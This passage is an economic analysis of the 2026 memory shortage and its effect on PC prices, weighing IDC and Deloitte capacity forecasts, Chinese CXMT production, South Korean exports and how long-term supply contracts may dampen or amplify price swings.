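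IDC does not expect a rebound even if AI cools off, according to *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026). This is plausible for PC sales, because a slump in AI spending could hurt the whole economy and people can keep an old laptop for another year. Memory prices seem more likely to fall, since manufacturers could switch wafers from AI memory to PC memory.

New factories will matter most after 2027. IDC expects extra capacity to bring some relief from the second half of 2028, while Deloitte expects none until at least 2029. The two forecasts may be closer than they look, because IDC could be counting from the first output of new production lines and Deloitte from when that output makes a real difference. IDC also expects manufacturers to serve AI and server customers first, so announcements of new factories are a poor guide for someone waiting to buy a laptop. A better guide is how many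 gigabytes of DRAM manufacturers ship for PCs each quarter.

Chen bases much of his optimism on Chinese production. If CXMT's share of world DRAM output is similar to its 10% share of revenue, a 50% increase in its production would raise world supply by 5%. KB estimates that demand exceeds supply by more than ten percentage points, so this would not end the shortage. But if PCs use a fifth of the world's DRAM, the extra supply would cover a quarter of what PC makers need.

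PC makers would not get all of the Chinese memory, since Chinese phone makers and data centers need it too. Politics also limits who can buy it. Apple is considering CXMT as a supplier, but CXMT is on a Pentagon blacklist. Still, by December, Chinese expansion and weaker demand were halting the price rise in general-purpose memory, according to Edaily's *중국칩 물량 공세·수요 위축…메모리 의존 높은 韓 수출 비상* (2026). South Korea has reason to worry, as memory makes up nearly half of its exports.

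Two measurements would test Chen's argument: CXMT's quarterly output in gigabytes, and the difference between what Chinese and Korean suppliers charge a PC maker for the same DDR5 module. If Chinese modules are clearly cheaper and large brands can buy them in quantity, the Korean companies will have to lower their prices or give up some of the PC market.

Sources also disagree about whether memory prices will ever crash again as they did after earlier shortages. Gamers Nexus argues that long-term contracts have ended the industry's usual cycle of booms and slumps. The price caps in these contracts are one reason for the slower increases at the end of 2026, and the minimum prices should likewise slow any fall.

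For PC makers without such contracts, the swings could become larger. Suppose 60% of memory goes to customers who must take a fixed amount, and production then exceeds demand by 5%. Memory manufacturers have to sell the surplus in the remaining 40% of the market, where it amounts to 12.5% of supply. A shortage is concentrated in the same way, which is partly why PC makers have suffered so much from this one, but they could also benefit most from the next glut.

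The contracts will be tested when the spot price of memory falls below their minimum price. If cloud companies keep paying the minimum, memory manufacturers will have the money to keep building through a slump, and the cycle will have weakened. If they renegotiate or resell memory they don't need, the price of PC memory could fall as suddenly as it rose in 2025.
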